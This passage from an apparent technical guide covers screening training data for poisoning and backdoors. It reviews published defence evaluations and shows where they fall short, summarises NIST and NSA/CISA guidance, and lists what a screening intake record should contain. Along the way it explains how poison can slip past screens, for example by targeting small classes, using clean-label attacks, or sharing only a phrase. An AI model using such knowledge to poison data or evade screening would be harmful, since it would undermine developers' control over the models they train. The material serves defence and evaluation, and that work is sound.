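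Passing the test shows only that the screens catch the types and amounts of poison planted in that dataset. The defender can plant only what they have thought of, and a real attacker may know which screens the defender uses. It helps if someone who knows the screens but didn't build them chooses some of the types to plant.

### Common flaws in published tests

Published results have many of the weaknesses that this procedure tries to avoid. In November 2025, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge", reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. They found that:

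- about 73% of the defences relied on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, while about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K
- most tests used visible triggers and changed labels, and few used clean-label poison
- 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence
- about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run
- most didn't discuss what the defence does to a model when there is no poison.

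Fewer than 5% of the defences work purely on the data before training, so the screens an organisation would run first are the least supported by evidence.

Abad and colleagues then ran about 2,800 successful experiments of their own with 15 or so defences, three image datasets, four kinds of network and five attacks. On CIFAR-100, the spectral test did badly. The second column below isn't from the paper. It assumes that all the poisoned images get one label, in a dataset with 500 images per class:

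| Poison share of the whole dataset | Share of the target class | Attack success after the spectral test | Accuracy after the spectral test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 69.1% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% | 46.5% |

These are averages over networks and attacks, including a clean-label attack to which the second column doesn't apply. For the other attacks, poison made up at least half the target class in the last three rows, which breaks the test's assumption that most of the class is clean. The table is good evidence that the test can fail on a dataset with small classes, but little evidence about whether it would find poison that makes up 5% of a class.

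According to NIST's taxonomy, cleaning the training data works better when poison makes up a relatively large share of it. For outlier tests, this is true only while the poison remains a minority of the group being compared.

Meta-Sift shows why a test needs more than one dataset and more than one measure. Testing it only on CIFAR-100 would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing it only on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100, it left a network with 12.6% accuracy even when there was no poison. On ImageNet-1K, it was the only method that worked well, with attack success of at most about 1% and accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%.

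When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, attack success also varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. Many published results, including several in earlier sections, come from a single run, which is a reason to distrust small differences between them.

Abad and colleagues conclude that current practice may substantially overestimate how well defences work. Their own experiments probably underestimate it, as they acknowledge, because they used every method's default settings. Those settings matter a great deal for a test that decides how many examples to remove based on a guess about the share that is poisoned. All the experiments used images, so they don't show how inaccurate published results for text or code are.

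### Official guidance

NIST's taxonomy catalogues attacks and mitigations but sets no minimum performance for a screen. For poisoning, it describes cleaning the training data, controlling access to it, and attesting to its origin and integrity once it is clean. It also describes poison forensics, which traces an attack back to the training data after someone detects the attack in use. NIST notes that most backdoor mitigations target fixed triggers in image classifiers, and it calls for more research.

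The other main document is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

The agencies recommend that organisations:

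- check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and sign it digitally at that point
- record every later change in a signed, append-only ledger
- validate the metadata and look for duplicates and near-duplicates
- run anomaly detection, and clean the data before every training or fine-tuning run
- stop the run if the database fails its certificate check.

They also call for dataset curators and model developers to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. But they prescribe no filtering method and describe filtering as "a best-effort endeavor", so an organisation could follow all of this advice and still have a screen that catches very little.

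Three of the recommendations need care. The agencies say not to store suspicious data, but deleting it destroys evidence, so it's better to quarantine it where no training job can read it. They suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which helps only if the websites are independent. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this to work, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments it sometimes made the attack stronger.

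As of November 2026, neither document appears to have a successor. NIST's publication page for the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists a corrected file from April 2025 and an error to be fixed in a future update. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published separate guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. In March 2026, a group of agencies including the NSA released a joint version, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which covers data, models, software and hardware but doesn't replace the 2025 guidance.

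NIST is also turning its taxonomy into specific security controls. A draft outline, NIST (2026), proposes controls for input validation, provenance, integrity and separate test environments, and schedules the final series for 2027 if resources allow. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* to comply with an executive order, but earlier drafts still have "AI" in their titles.

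### The intake record

The intake record should let someone who took no part in the screening judge how well it was done, and repeat it if necessary. It needs to contain:

- **The data:** the provenance record and checksum of every delivery, and the same for any starting model
- **The reference:** where the trusted batch came from, who checked it and how
- **The screens:** the order, software versions, settings and thresholds, with the date on which somebody fixed each threshold
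- **The flags:** which screens flagged each record, since totals alone don't reveal whether two screens missed the same planted examples
- **The clusters:** the full report from before deletion, and the rule for choosing which copy to keep
- **The decisions:** who reviewed what, how many records they restored and why, and which sources they rejected
- **The planted tests:** the types and quantities, the recall of each screen and of all of them together, the attack success rates with and without screening, and the number of runs
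- **The gaps:** any screen that the defender skipped, any planted type that got through, and who accepted the risk
- **The result:** the proportions of the final mixture, the outcome of the tests on it, and the checksum of the files that the training job actually read.

A useful entry includes counts and test results, because a later reader learns almost nothing from "Screened for poison, none found". For example, the team could write that the screens flagged 10,223 of 1,000,000 records, that two reviewers read a random 300 and recognised no poison, and that the team quarantined all 10,223. They could add that in the planted tests the screens together caught 96 of 100 template documents but only 11 of 100 documents that shared nothing except a phrase.

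The record would also help an attacker, because it lists the thresholds and the types of poison that got through. The defender should sign it, store it in an append-only ledger, and limit who can read it.
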